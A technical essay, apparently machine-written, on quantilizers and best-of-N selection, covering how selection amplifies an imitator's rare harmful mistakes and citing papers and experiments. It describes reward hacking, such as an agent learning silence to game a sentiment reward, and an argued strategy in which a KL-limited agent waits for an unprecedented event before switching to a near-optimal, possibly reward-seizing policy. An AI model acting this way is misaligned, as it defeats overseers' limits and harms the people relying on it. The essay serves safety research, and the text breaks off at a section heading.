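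If one decision in 1,000 would delete the only backup, and people stop in 99.9% of those cases, an imitator that stops in 90% of them has underestimated the precaution by only about a tenth. Yet it deletes the only backup once in 10,000 decisions, 100 times as often as people do. A designer checking the imitator for strange behaviour might find none, since deleting an old backup is ordinary and the imitator's only error is failing to stop when a person would have.

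## When selection favours the imitator's mistakes

The factor of 1/q in the bound is a worst case, which occurs only if every harmful action ranks above the cutoff. In practice, the danger of a learned base depends on how the proxy score ranks the imitator's *mistakes*, the actions that are much more probable under M than among people.

### The lift

The *lift* of the mistakes is the chance that a mistaken action lands in the top fraction q, divided by q:

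L = P(top fraction | mistake)/q.

Selection changes the frequency of mistakes by exactly this factor:

S(mistakes) = L × M(mistakes).

If an action's score is unrelated to whether it is a mistake, 1% of mistakes land in the top 1%, so the lift is 1 and mistakes are as common in the output as in the base distribution. The lift is 0 if every mistake ranks below the cutoff, and it is at most 1/q.

In the running example, with M(A) = 10<sup>-4</sup> and q = 0.01, deleting the only backup always had the top score, so its lift was 100. Suppose instead that the backups vary in size and only 30% of the deletions free enough space to reach the top 1%. The lift is then 0.3/0.01 = 30, so 0.3% of outputs are mistakes.

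The average lift over all mistakes can mislead when some do more harm than others. Suppose 99% of an imitator's mistakes are harmless typing errors that never reach the top 1%, and the other 1% are deletions that always do. Mistakes as a whole are then as common in the output as in the base, a lift of 1, but deletions are 100 times as common. To assess safety, a designer needs the lift of the harmful mistakes, weighted by how much harm each does.

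For best-of-N, the lift changes gradually with an action's rank. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for an action's lift, Nu<sup>N−1</sup>, where u is the share of the base distribution that scores lower. With N = 100, the lift is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th.

### Which mistakes score well

Many mistakes score badly because they make the action fail. For example, a command with a misspelt folder name frees no space, so selection removes it. Other mistakes, such as an odd phrase in a log message, don't affect the score.

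Missing precautions tend to raise an action's score, and so its rank, because they do so whenever the precaution reduces what the score measures. If the score measures freed space, an administrator who spots the only backup would keep it and free nothing, while an imitator that misses this would delete it and free as much space as with any other deletion.

More generally, a high-scoring action that people avoid is more likely to be harmful than an average mistake. The score rewards free space, which administrators also want, so if they never take an action that would free a lot of it, they probably have a reason that the score omits. But people also overlook good ideas, and MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would find some of them. The score and the human probability alone can't distinguish harmful actions from overlooked good ones, since both score highly and people rarely take either.

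Mistakes can have a high lift even if they score worse than ordinary actions on average. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve and that mistakes are too rare to move the cutoff.

| Scores of the mistakes | Lift at q = 0.1 | Lift at q = 0.01 | Lift at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for ordinary actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average one standard deviation lower, same spread | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
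| Average one standard deviation higher, same spread | 3.9 | 9.2 | 18 |
| Average one standard deviation lower, twice the spread | 1.3 | 4.8 | 20 |

In the last row, a typical mistake scores worse than a typical ordinary action, but mistakes' scores vary so much that mistakes are over-represented among the highest-scoring actions. The lift keeps growing as q shrinks, because extreme scores come mostly from the wider distribution.

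Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same reversal for best-of-N. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If wrong answers have a lower average score but a larger spread, right answers tend to win at small N and wrong ones at large N. The change comes at roughly

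N = exp((μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)²/(2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. If wrong answers score two standard deviations lower on average and vary 1.5 times as much, the turnover comes at about 3,000 candidates.

This formula leaves out how common wrong answers are, and rare mistakes come to dominate the output only at a much smaller q. In the last row of the table, mistakes with a base probability of 10<sup>-4</sup> would make up half of the output only at a q of about one in five million. They could do serious damage at a much larger q, since at q = 0.001 they are already 20 times as common in the output as in the base.

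Real scores often show this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

Selection still helps in most cases. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six were all in code generation, and in those six, incorrect programs had a lift above 1. With the worst of these reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

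These measurements concern common failures, which can't have a very high lift. If 30% of programs are wrong, their lift is at most 3.3, because at that point every program in the output is wrong. A mistake with a base probability of one in 10,000 can reach a lift of 100 at q = 0.01. A reward model's success in ranking common wrong answers is therefore weak evidence about the lift of rare ones.

### Heavy-tailed score errors

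An action's score is often the sum U = V + X of its true usefulness V and an error X. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, so very large errors are rare but not negligible.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q is the base probability of exceeding the threshold, so raising the threshold lowers q. They assume that the error X and the usefulness V are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than that of usefulness, the average usefulness of the selected actions falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without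 limit.

Suppose a faulty scorer adds an enormous bonus to one action in 1,000, regardless of what the action is. At q = 0.01, actions with the bonus make up a tenth of the top fraction. At q = 0.001 they make up all of it, and the quantilizer is in effect drawing at random from its base distribution. The imitator's mistakes are then as common among the selected actions as in the base (a lift of 1), so an independent heavy-tailed error removes the benefit of selection without making the agent more dangerous than the imitator.

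The danger comes from reward model errors that favour the imitator's mistakes. If the reward model gives the same bonus to 30% of mistakes and 0.1% of other actions, selection multiplies the probability of a mistake by about 30 at q = 0.01 and by nearly 300 at q = 0.001. At the smaller q, mistakes with a base probability of 10<sup>-4</sup> make up almost 3% of the output. It is plausible that reward errors would favour mistakes, because a reward model learns mostly from ordinary answers and is probably less reliable on strange ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice.

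Errors that depend on the action can cause harm even when they aren't heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on an answer's true quality. As N grows, best-of-N converges on answers of whatever quality has the largest spread of errors. If that quality is poor, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations with this kind of failure, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

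Current reward models show little sign of heavy tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were distributed close to a bell curve. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, and the highest-scoring sequence they found had a probability of about e<sup>-1340</sup> under the language model. A maximiser that searches all texts might find such a sequence, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make it at most 100 times as likely, so it would still practically never produce it.

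If heavy tails did appear, a density-ratio limit would be safer than a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, an agent can stay arbitrarily close to its base in KL divergence and reach an arbitrarily high average score, yet be no more useful than the base. It does so by taking a few very high-scoring actions slightly more often. In reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 caps the rise in score for a broad class of heavy tails. For best-of-N, the rise grows no faster than a power of ln N. But this cap doesn't make the selected actions useful. The quantilizer in the bonus example does no better than its base, despite having a strict ratio limit.

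Demski and Garrabrant worry that performance can improve until the system fails, and this worry also applies to best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact results of best-of-N for a small set of outputs, using a score that overrates rare, poor ones. The true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as N grows, then falls towards 0.10. For a quantilizer, actions in the top-scoring 0.01% of the base make up 1% of the output at q = 0.01, 10% at q = 0.001 and all of it at q = 0.0001. Good results at one value of q are therefore poor evidence about results at a much smaller value.

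### A near-optimal policy inside the imitator

So far the lift has depended on how the mistakes happen to score. Theorem 1 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes an imitator that gives some probability to the highest-scoring behaviour available, regardless of what its demonstrators did.

The imitator is an idealised Bayesian learner that uses *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every program that could predict a person's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2<sup>−length</sup>, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The learner then multiplies each weight by the probability the program gave to what the person did, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

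The *complexity* K of something is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The argument then has six steps.

1. Choose an event E that has never happened in the demonstrations and happens now. On the file server, it might be the log reaching entry number 2<sup>20</sup>.
2. Take any program that models the administrators, and alter it. The altered program makes the same predictions until E happens. From then on it searches for a policy whose expected score exceeds a target v, just below the maximum, and predicts that the administrators will follow that policy.
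3. The original and altered programs gave the same probability to every past action, since E had not yet happened. The demonstrations therefore give no reason to prefer either.
4. The altered program is longer by at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits. Here u is a number that tells the search when it has reached the target, and d is the length of the code for the search and the switch. The altered program's weight is therefore at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the original's.
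5. The same alteration works for every program, so together the altered programs hold at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the total weight.
6. After E, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The KL divergence from that policy to the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

This can happen however safe the demonstrators are. Even if the administrators have protected every backup for years, "careful until entry 2<sup>20</sup>, then maximises free space" fits their behaviour so far as well as "always careful" does. The imitator assigns more probability to the simpler explanation, but still assigns some to the other.

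An agent with a KL limit can take advantage of this by waiting. Imitating people uses none of its allowance, so it does that until a simple unprecedented event happens, then switches to the near-optimal policy, which uses at most Δ bits. The paper assumes, rather than proves, that an advanced agent's near-optimal policy would be harmful, because the surest way to a near-maximal reward may be to take control of the reward from people. On the file server, the policy would be harmful even if the only flaw in the score were that it ignores the value of backups.

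### How slowly more data helps

More demonstrations rule out some altered programs. If the administrators are still careful after entry 2<sup>20</sup>, the program that predicted a change there loses its weight. The remaining unprecedented events are more complex, so Δ rises.

Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the time is now T". Some enormous values of T, such as 2<sup>1000</sup>, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple date ahead. Typical numbers take more bits to specify as they get larger, about 20 for one near a million and about 30 for one near a billion. If every number were typical, the weight of a change at the next entry would be roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations,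 much as with add-one smoothing.

That date may be very far ahead. The proposition covers events at any later time, and an agent that makes a million decisions will never reach decision number 2<sup>1000</sup>. For a real agent, the relevant event is the simplest new one within its working life, and the proposition gives no figure for how simple that is. The paper argues on practical grounds that new situations keep turning up anyway, as developers of self-driving cars have found despite enormous datasets.

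### Does the theorem apply to quantilizers?

The paper states Theorem 1 only for KL divergence, so applying it to quantilizers is an inference. Step 6 of the proof in the appendix supports that inference by showing that the density ratio of the near-optimal policy to the imitator is at most 2<sup>Δ</sup> for every sequence of actions. This is stronger than a limit on KL divergence, and it is the kind of limit that a quantilizer satisfies.

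Suppose the agent chooses once among complete plans, and the environment is predictable enough that the near-optimal policy amounts to a single plan. The imitator gives this plan a probability of at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup>, even though people might never carry it out. Because the plan scores close to the maximum, the quantilizer raises its probability as much as it can. It therefore outputs a near-optimal plan with probability at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup>/q, or every time if q is 2<sup>−Δ</sup> or less.

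| Δ (bits) | Guaranteed share of near-optimal plans at q = 0.01 | Guaranteed share at q = 10<sup>-6</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0095% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0.093% |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10<sup>-29</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>-25</sup> |

The true value of Δ is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. The paper calls d small because it covers only a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But 100 bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and a program that does all this is likely to be longer. At q = 0.01, selection can make up for only 6.6 bits, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply at a moderate q. This doesn't make the agent safe, because 2<sup>−Δ</sup> is only a lower limit, and the imitator may give harmful plans far more probability for ordinary reasons, such as a missing precaution or a story about a villain in its training data.

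Quantilizers compare favourably with a KL limit. Suppose Δ is 100 and the imitator gives the near-optimal plan a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>. An agent allowed a KL divergence of up to 4.6 nats from the imitator could carry out the plan in about 7% of its runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is also 4.6 nats from its base, but would carry out the plan less than once in 10<sup>28</sup> runs.

This advantage can disappear if the agent selects at every step and the plan departs gradually from normal behaviour. Suppose the plan's improbability is spread evenly over 16 steps, each with a probability of about 1.3% given the ones before it. If the plan's next step always has the top score, it fills the whole top 1%, and the agent follows the plan with certainty. If a single step instead accounts for all of the improbability, the agent almost never takes that step.

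The most obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody can build the imitator it describes, because Solomonoff induction isn't computable. The paper lists this as the main limitation of its negative results. It argues that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, systems that come closer to it may fail too. It also cites an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. The paper's experiment with a language model supports part of the argument, but it doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple.

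Another difficulty is that the altered programs in the proof can search for as long as they need to, while a trained network has only limited computation for each token. An imitator that can't solve a Sudoku puzzle won't write a near-optimal plan for a much harder task, even if the program that describes the search is short. On the file server, this limit offers little protection, because a near-optimal plan may be a single command that deletes the backup.

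## Experiments that select from learned human-like bases

The first quantilizer experiments used small games, in which researchers could calculate the true reward and compare it with the score the agent saw. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a grid of 25 tiles. Up to four goal tiles give a true reward of 0.9, while one faulty tile appears to give 1 but actually gives nothing. Quantilizing agents did better than two standard reward-maximising learners, which could not learn to avoid the faulty tile. With four goal tiles, an agent that picks evenly among the tiles that appear to give at least 0.8 will choose the faulty one only one time in five, whereas a maximiser keeps choosing it. These agents had no human behaviour to imitate, so the experiment tested only the effect of errors in the score.

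### Three games with human players

Carey added human demonstrations in 2019. Carey gave each of three existing games a flawed proxy score and hid the true performance measure from the agents.

| Game | Human runs | Proxy score | True performance | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
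| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand and split the Hopper runs with a student volunteer. (The separate counts for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735, not 3,835.) The pinball games came from a public collection of Atari games played by people.

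Carey ranked the human runs by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network by behavioural cloning on the players' actions in those runs. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value. A network trained on all the human runs served as the plain imitator, and a reinforcement learning agent maximised the proxy score.

The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximisers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation at q = 0.01, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the maximisers.

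The poor result in Video Pinball is surprising because it is the only one of the three games where Carey's theorems give a quantilizer a useful guarantee. The bumper penalty can only lower performance, while in the other two games the score may leave out benefits of any size. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee a minimum performance but not an improvement over imitation. In Hopper, players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top-scoring runs were good to copy.

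Carey names two sources of error that could weaken the guarantee in practice. The agents learn from only a sample of human runs, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem. Both errors were probably large in Video Pinball, where the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The proxy score there showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the network didn't learn to play like the high-scoring players whose games it trained on. In Hopper, the agent also took the average of its predicted movements instead of drawing one at random, so its behaviour could differ from the players' even if its predictions were right.

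These agents select before they imitate, whereas the quantilizers in earlier sections imitate first. The order matters for the bound. The top-scoring human runs have an expected cost of at most E<sub>H</sub>[c]/q. If the network's imitation of those runs adds an excess cost X′, the total is at most

E<sub>H</sub>[c]/q + X′,

compared with (E<sub>H</sub>[c] + X)/q when selection comes second. Selecting first means that nothing multiplies the imitation error by 1/q, but the network has only a fraction q of the data to learn from.

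On the file server with 5,000 records, 5,000 possible actions and add-one smoothing, keeping the top 1% of records leaves 50. An imitator trained on those 50 deletes the only backup with probability 1/5,050, or about 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, whereas selecting after training can result in a probability of 10<sup>-2</sup>. But 99% of the imitator's probability now comes from smoothing rather than the records, so it has hardly learned the task.

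None of these experiments measures rare harm. The failures in Carey's games were common and mild, and five training runs can show only large differences in average performance. If one human pinball game in 10,000 had contained a disaster, there would have been a 96% chance that the 380 human games included no disasters. An agent that caused disasters at 100 times the human rate would still have avoided them in 99% of its games.

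### A teacher that learns to say nothing

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* includes an experiment with a much larger imitator, a version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. An agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's. Each time the student finishes a reply, a second model rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

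The agent starts out behaving like Mixtral, and reinforcement learning then changes its behavior. The researchers wanted a firm limit on that change. A fixed penalty per token didn't work well, since the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never improved at all. They therefore built the limit into the network, giving the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation. Three training runs used 20 nats and four used 10, but the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

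With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges use very few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't make silence certain, but it used almost its whole budget moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

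Most of the divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the limit on total divergence the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence over a conversation, because the average per token can look small even when the agent has permanently stopped behaving normally.

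The researchers then used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. It rated the 10-nat agent above plain Mixtral in 15% of pairs and the 20-nat agent above it in 11%. It rated the 20-nat agent's conversation as the more complex or unpredictable one in only 4% of pairs. These quality ratings come from an old model, and the agent's silence was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is ln(1/q), apart from a small correction if one action straddles the cutoff. A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to q = e<sup>-10</sup>, or about 4.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, and 20 nats to about 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. Both select far more strongly than q = 0.01, which has a divergence of 4.6 nats.

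A KL budget is still looser than the equivalent quantile, because it limits only the average logarithm of the density ratio. If Mixtral gives a bizarre conversation a probability of one in a billion, an agent with a budget of 10 nats could have that conversation about half the time, while a quantilizer with q = 4.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> could have it at most once in 45,000 conversations.

The 10-nat agent did not make silence certain, which suggests that Mixtral gives wholly silent conversations a probability below e<sup>-10</sup>, assuming that training found the best strategy the budget allowed. If so, a quantilizer that chose once among complete conversations at q = 0.01 would be wholly silent in fewer than one in 200 conversations. The experiment is therefore better evidence against KL budgets of this size than against a quantilizer with a moderate q.

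The paper's evidence about imitation error is indirect. The researchers think that fewer than one in e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student's remarks. They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model. They didn't check this against the training data. Programs often drop text when extracting it from web pages, so records of conversations may contain many empty turns. If so, Mixtral would be predicting its training text accurately, but that text would be a poor record of how teachers behave.

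### Best-of-N and correct answers

Best-of-N is easy to run on a language model, so many more experiments use it. Most measure how often the selected answer is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small tuned model, and selected one with the OASST reward model. Accuracy rose with N and then fell on all three tests.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | With a penalty for unusual answers, N = 512 | Choosing the most typical answer, N = 512 |
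|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty comes from a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. It predicts badly on unusual answers, and the method subtracts its prediction error from the reward model's score. The last column shows the results of picking the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model's score. This gave the best results at N = 512 on two of the three tests, although the network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

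This repair helps with errors in the score, but it would catch only some of an imitator's mistakes, because the network learns what is ordinary from the language model's own answers. It would penalize a plan that is strange for both the model and people, but deleting an old backup without checking for a newer one would count as ordinary.

A better reward model can also prevent the fall. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) combined several language models with four reward models and drew up to 8,192 answers per question. Compared with a single draw, best-of-8,192 made Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST, and 13.1% more accurate with the largest. The same base distribution can thus give good or bad results at the same N, depending on the reward model.

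Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall mathematically, with an argument similar to the cost bound. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the base. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the average squared error on selected answers is at most Nε², and the average size of the error is at most √N × ε. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.9 at N = 8,192. In the worst case, the loss does grow in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

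The opposing consideration is *coverage*, or how readily the base produces good answers. A smaller coverage coefficient means better coverage. If one answer in 50 is good and the ideal policy draws only from those, the coefficient is 50, and best-of-N needs at least several times 50 draws to find a good answer reliably.

Coverage matters for usefulness but is almost no guide to an imitator's safety, because a base can cover good answers very well and still contain harmful ones that no person would give. Suppose an imitator wrongly gives a probability of 10<sup>-4</sup> to deleting the only backup and slightly lowers the probability of every other action to compensate. The coverage coefficient rises only from 50 to 50.005, but the risk of losing the backup becomes 100 times what it would be with the administrators themselves.

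Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that is closer to a quantilizer than best-of-N is. Their algorithm rejects every answer that scores below a cutoff and accepts those above it with a probability that rises with the score. This limits the density ratio to roughly the maximum reward divided by a setting β, no matter how many answers the algorithm draws. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, the algorithm made Phi-3-Mini 0.9% more accurate than a single draw, while best-of-N made it 5.6% less accurate. With better reward models, the two methods often performed about equally well. The researchers picked the best β for each comparison, which a developer couldn't do without the correct answers.

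Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether earlier analyses were too hard on best-of-N because they judged it by expected true reward. Their paper adopts assumptions they consider closer to practice. However, the quantilizer bound limits expected harm, and a measure that ignored severity could miss rare but severe harms entirely.

### Where the fall begins

A developer might hope to raise N until quality peaks and then stop. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a theorem in support of this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state that if the true reward is bounded and never negative, its average either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once.

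The theorem needs a further condition, as an example shows. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and a reward of 0 otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-N is then

0.9<sup>N</sup> − 0.5<sup>N</sup> + 1 − 0.9999<sup>N</sup>.

It rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.60 at N = 3, falls to 0.01 at N = 50, and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 10,000. The result does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once moving up the ranking, but a designer can't assume this without knowing what the highest-scoring actions do.

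Khalaf and colleagues sampled 12,600 answers from a small language model for each of 800 prompts. They used a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They tested best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score from N samples. In the runs where true reward peaked and then fell, they could find the best N, and choosing answers at random, weighted by proxy score, also avoided the fall. Tuning these methods requires a sample of true rewards. In a separate test, the proxy matched the true reward except in the top 5% of answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about N = 50, the weighted random choice earned around 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

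### Safety violations by a robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot study from the introduction, is the closest recent test of harm, as opposed to wrong answers. It counts how often a simulated robot arm breaks a safety rule, for example by touching a person's hand. The robot's policy proposes up to 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, such as incorrect object positions or an incorrect value for how strongly the arm responds.

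Over all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 reduced violations from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1% with the flawed simulators, and to 4.5% with a perfect one. Selection therefore helped slightly on average even when the score was wrong, but in some tasks it was clearly harmful. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. The researchers chose such cases because they showed the effect strongly, and each had only ten episodes per setting.

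A more revealing measure is how often the robot chose a movement that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. With errors in object positions, a rule that accepted only movements predicted to be safe made this mistake in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. No filter based on the same predictions could remove these mistakes.

The robot also makes a new selection every five control steps, up to 40 times in an episode. The worst-case factor for a whole episode at N = 75 is therefore 75<sup>40</sup>, so the cost bound gives no protection. The moderate results show that typical behaviour can be much better than the worst case when violations are common and usually lower the score.

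### What the experiments varied

To test whether imitation error breaks a quantilizer's guarantee, researchers would have to vary the imitator while holding the score and q fixed. These experiments mostly keep the same imitator and vary the score or q.

| Experiment | Base distribution | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Human game runs, imitated after selection | q | True performance in the game |
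| *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* | Mixtral | KL budget, conversation length | Silence, judged quality |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | One tuned Llama model | N, scoring method | Correct answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Four language models | Base model, reward model, N, selection method | Correct answers |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Small Pythia language models | Proxy accuracy, N, selection method | Rating by a larger reward model |
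| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* | One robot policy | Simulator errors, N, selection method | Task success, safety violations |

Only Huang and colleagues compare different base models, but those models differ in size, training data and tuning all at once, and the study doesn't measure how closely any of them matches people. In Carey's games, a smaller q changes the quality of the imitator by leaving fewer runs to learn from, but it also changes the strength of selection, so the two effects can't be separated.

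There also seems to be no published test of a standard quantilizer on a current language model. In a discussion of risk-averse AI published by Forethought, one writer calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Running one by sampling is straightforward, so the harder task is presumably training a single model to behave like a quantilizer without drawing many candidates each time.

Researchers could test imitation error directly by using LeBrun and colleagues' invented language, whose exact probabilities are known, to stand in for the human distribution. They could label a few very rare sentences as harmful, give them high scores, train imitators on different amounts of data, and run the same quantilizer on each. With the figures from the running example, an imitator that makes a harmful sentence 100 times too likely would produce it about ten times in 1,000 outputs at q = 0.01, while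 a perfect imitator would most likely never produce it. This would take about 100,000 draws from each imitator.

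## Measuring the imitator's own rare harms

The cost bound holds for whatever distribution the agent samples from, so a designer could estimate the imitator's expected cost E<sub>M</sub>[c] from tests and divide it by q, without comparing the imitator with people. The imitator is easier to study than people in one respect, because the company has only 5,000 records of its administrators' decisions but can draw as many plans from the imitator as its budget allows and try them on a copy of the server.

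### How many clean samples a promise takes

Suppose every harmful plan has a cost of 1, and the company promises that the quantilizer will do harm in at most one decision in 10,000. At q = 0.01, the imitator's own rate of harmful plans, p, must then be at most one in a million. Finding no harm in n independent plans doesn't show that p is zero, because all n plans are harmless with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

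(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Cook (2010) derives in the same way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it hasn't yet gone wrong. Lowering the 3/n bound to one in a million requires three million samples with no harm.

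| Promised rate of harm | Quantile q | Highest allowed rate for the imitator | Clean samples of the imitator | Clean outputs of the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 3 billion |

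Ordinary safety tests are far smaller. The largest test suite in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result puts an upper limit of 0.14% on the imitator's rate of harm. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on an imitator with that rate could cause harm in up to 14% of its decisions.

To pass the test reliably, an imitator must be much safer than the limit. One that does harm exactly once in a million plans has only a 5% chance of producing three million clean ones. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about one in 58 million. An imitator exactly as safe as the administrators would therefore almost certainly fail. The company could allow one harmful plan, but would then need about 4.7 million samples for the same upper limit.

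The company also has to decide what rate to promise. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineering alone can't settle that choice, and compares it with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A rate that sounds small can be unacceptable when decisions are frequent. Cheng and colleagues point out that a one-in-a-thousand risk of a safety violation per ten seconds of driving means a violation about every three hours.

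### Testing the quantilizer's outputs

The company could instead test the actions that the quantilizer selects. To promise a harm rate of at most one in 10,000, it would then need to check 30,000 selected actions and find no harmful ones. At q = 0.01, each selection requires at least 100 draws from the imitator, so the agent still generates about three million candidate actions. But it ranks them automatically by score, and reviewers judge only the 30,000 it selects.

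This test is also better at finding harms that selection favours. In the running example, the imitator deletes the only backup once in 10,000 plans and the quantilizer does so once in 100 decisions. A sample of 300 of the quantilizer's outputs would have a 95% chance of including a deletion, while the same chance would require 30,000 plans straight from the imitator. Harmful plans that never reach the top 1% don't appear in the test, because the quantilizer never chooses them.

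However, the result applies to only one score. If the company switches from counting gigabytes to counting money saved, different plans rank highest and it has to redo the 30,000 reviews. A test of the imitator covers every possible score, including any the company writes later, and gives a guarantee for every q. The two approaches take about the same number of reviews when the company wants to test 100 scores.

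If the score will never change, the theorem adds little, because testing outputs works for any agent, including a maximiser, and doesn't depend on the limit on density ratios. After retraining the imitator or changing its prompt, the company has to repeat whichever test it uses.

### Who judges the samples

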